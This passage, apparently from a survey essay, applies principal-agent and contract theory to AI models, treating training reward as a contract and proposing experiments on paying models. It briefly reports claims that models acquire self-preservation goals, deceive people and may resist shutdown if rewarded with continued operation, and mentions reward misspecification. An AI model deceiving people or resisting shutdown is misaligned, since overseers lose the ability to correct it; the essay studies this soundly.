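This kind of incentive works only on a model with lasting goals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people to pursue them. If so, offering continued operation as a reward is risky, as Su acknowledges, because a model that gains more from staying in operation has more reason to resist a shutdown.

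An AI model that could keep its pay might also accumulate wealth. The agent often earns more than its costs, as in the bug fix with three possible causes, where it gains 0.05 at the firm's best share. Economists call this surplus an *agency rent*. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* describes such rents as "what make AI rich" and explains that they tend to be higher for more complex tasks. A principal could also fine an AI model that had savings, whereas limited liability rules out fines in the standard model.

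### Training reward as a contract

Developers today can change a model's behaviour by training it, so they do not need to pay it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) argues that this arrangement is a contract between the developer and the model. The contract consists of an action and a reward function, which sets a reward for each combination of prompt and output. The developer sees the output but not the model's internal choice of action.

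On this view, the model implicitly accepts or rejects the contract, and rejection means that training fails to converge on the desired output. Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, Stańczak and colleagues regard such a contract as incomplete. For example, a reward meant to encourage helpful answers may produce long-winded ones if length raises the score.

The comparison between payment and reward works well for mistakes in the reward, which resemble mistakes in a performance measure, but less well for whether the agent accepts a contract. A worker turns down a contract when some alternative is better, but a model in training has no alternative to compare it with. Training can instead fail because the model almost never produces a behaviour that earns a reward.

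The comparison also breaks down over the price. A bonus leaves the principal with less money, whereas a higher score in training costs the developer nothing. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with a reward of 1 for each fixed bug, minus a penalty of λ per unit of computing cost. The agent scores highest if it chooses the set of steps S that maximises

f(S) − λc(S).

An agent paid a share α = 1/λ of the reward would make the same choice. If the developer sets λ to 1, the trained agent chooses as if it received the whole reward, but the developer keeps all of it. In the bug fix with three possible causes, the trained agent would then take all three steps. The developer would gain the full welfare of 0.40, compared with 0.25 when it pays an outside agent the share that is best for the developer.

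Training therefore removes the combinatorial model's central trade-off, in which inducing a better set of actions leaves the principal with a smaller share of the reward. The developer still has to measure success correctly, and training has to find the best set of actions.

### Do the model's wants stay fixed?

The main objection to treating reward as a contract is that a contract takes the agent's preferences as given, while training changes them. A repairman who works harder for a bonus may go back to his old habits when the bonus ends, but a model that learned in training to run the tests before submitting a patch will usually keep running them afterwards, when it no longer receives a reward.

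In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, Phelps gives an example from an experiment with an earlier OpenAI model, which had to choose a film for a user who wanted to watch Nazi propaganda. The model picked a romantic comedy and cited OpenAI's ethical guidelines. The preferences it had acquired in training overrode those of the user, who was supposed to be the principal.

If the objection is right, a customer's main problem is the model's hidden type rather than its hidden actions. In *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) recommend finding out what a model is like before adopting it, using published information about the model, benchmark results and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They treat incentives and monitoring as remedies for hidden actions. A firm that can't change a model's preferences would do better to spend its money on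 testing candidate models than on designing bonuses.

One reply is that contract theory requires only that an agent's choices match those of someone who weighs pay against cost, whatever the agent wants in a psychological sense. The bandit algorithm in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* has no feelings about money, but it learned to switch to a better model at close to the predicted share. Training might have a similar effect on a language model, because it reinforces behaviour that earns a high reward after subtracting any penalty for effort. Su also takes this position and does not claim that an agent feels loyalty or wants tenure.

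The reply has limits. Training can miss the best response. If a fix needs both a patch and a database migration, a model that never tries both together earns no reward, so training has no success to reinforce. A model trained at a single rate may also need more training before it responds to a new one, whereas a human contractor can respond as soon as the rate changes. The bandit algorithm didn't have this problem because the share changed each round and the algorithm observed it.

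A developer could help settle the matter by training copies of one model on the bug fix with three causes, each with a different penalty λ. The shares at which an agent changes its choice, 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5, correspond to penalties of 3, 2 and 1.25. If trained models act like the agent in the theory, copies with a penalty above 3 should do nothing, those between 2 and 3 should correct only the settings, those between 1.25 and 2 should also update the library, and those below 1.25 should take all three steps.

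The developer could then state a new penalty in the prompt without further training. If the copies immediately switched to the new best response, it would make sense to treat the reward as a kind of payment, but if they kept taking the same steps, the objection would be stronger. Sol and Nemotron adjusted immediately to new shares in Malenfant's game, but they were following an instruction to consider their own payoff, so their behaviour doesn't show that they valued the points.

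Testing whether a model values something it can keep would take longer. A principal could make the same promise of future computing credits to two copies of a model with memory, then pay only one. If both copies ended up working equally hard, the credits probably did not motivate them. If only the unpaid copy began to put in less effort, that would be evidence that a model can respond to payment itself.
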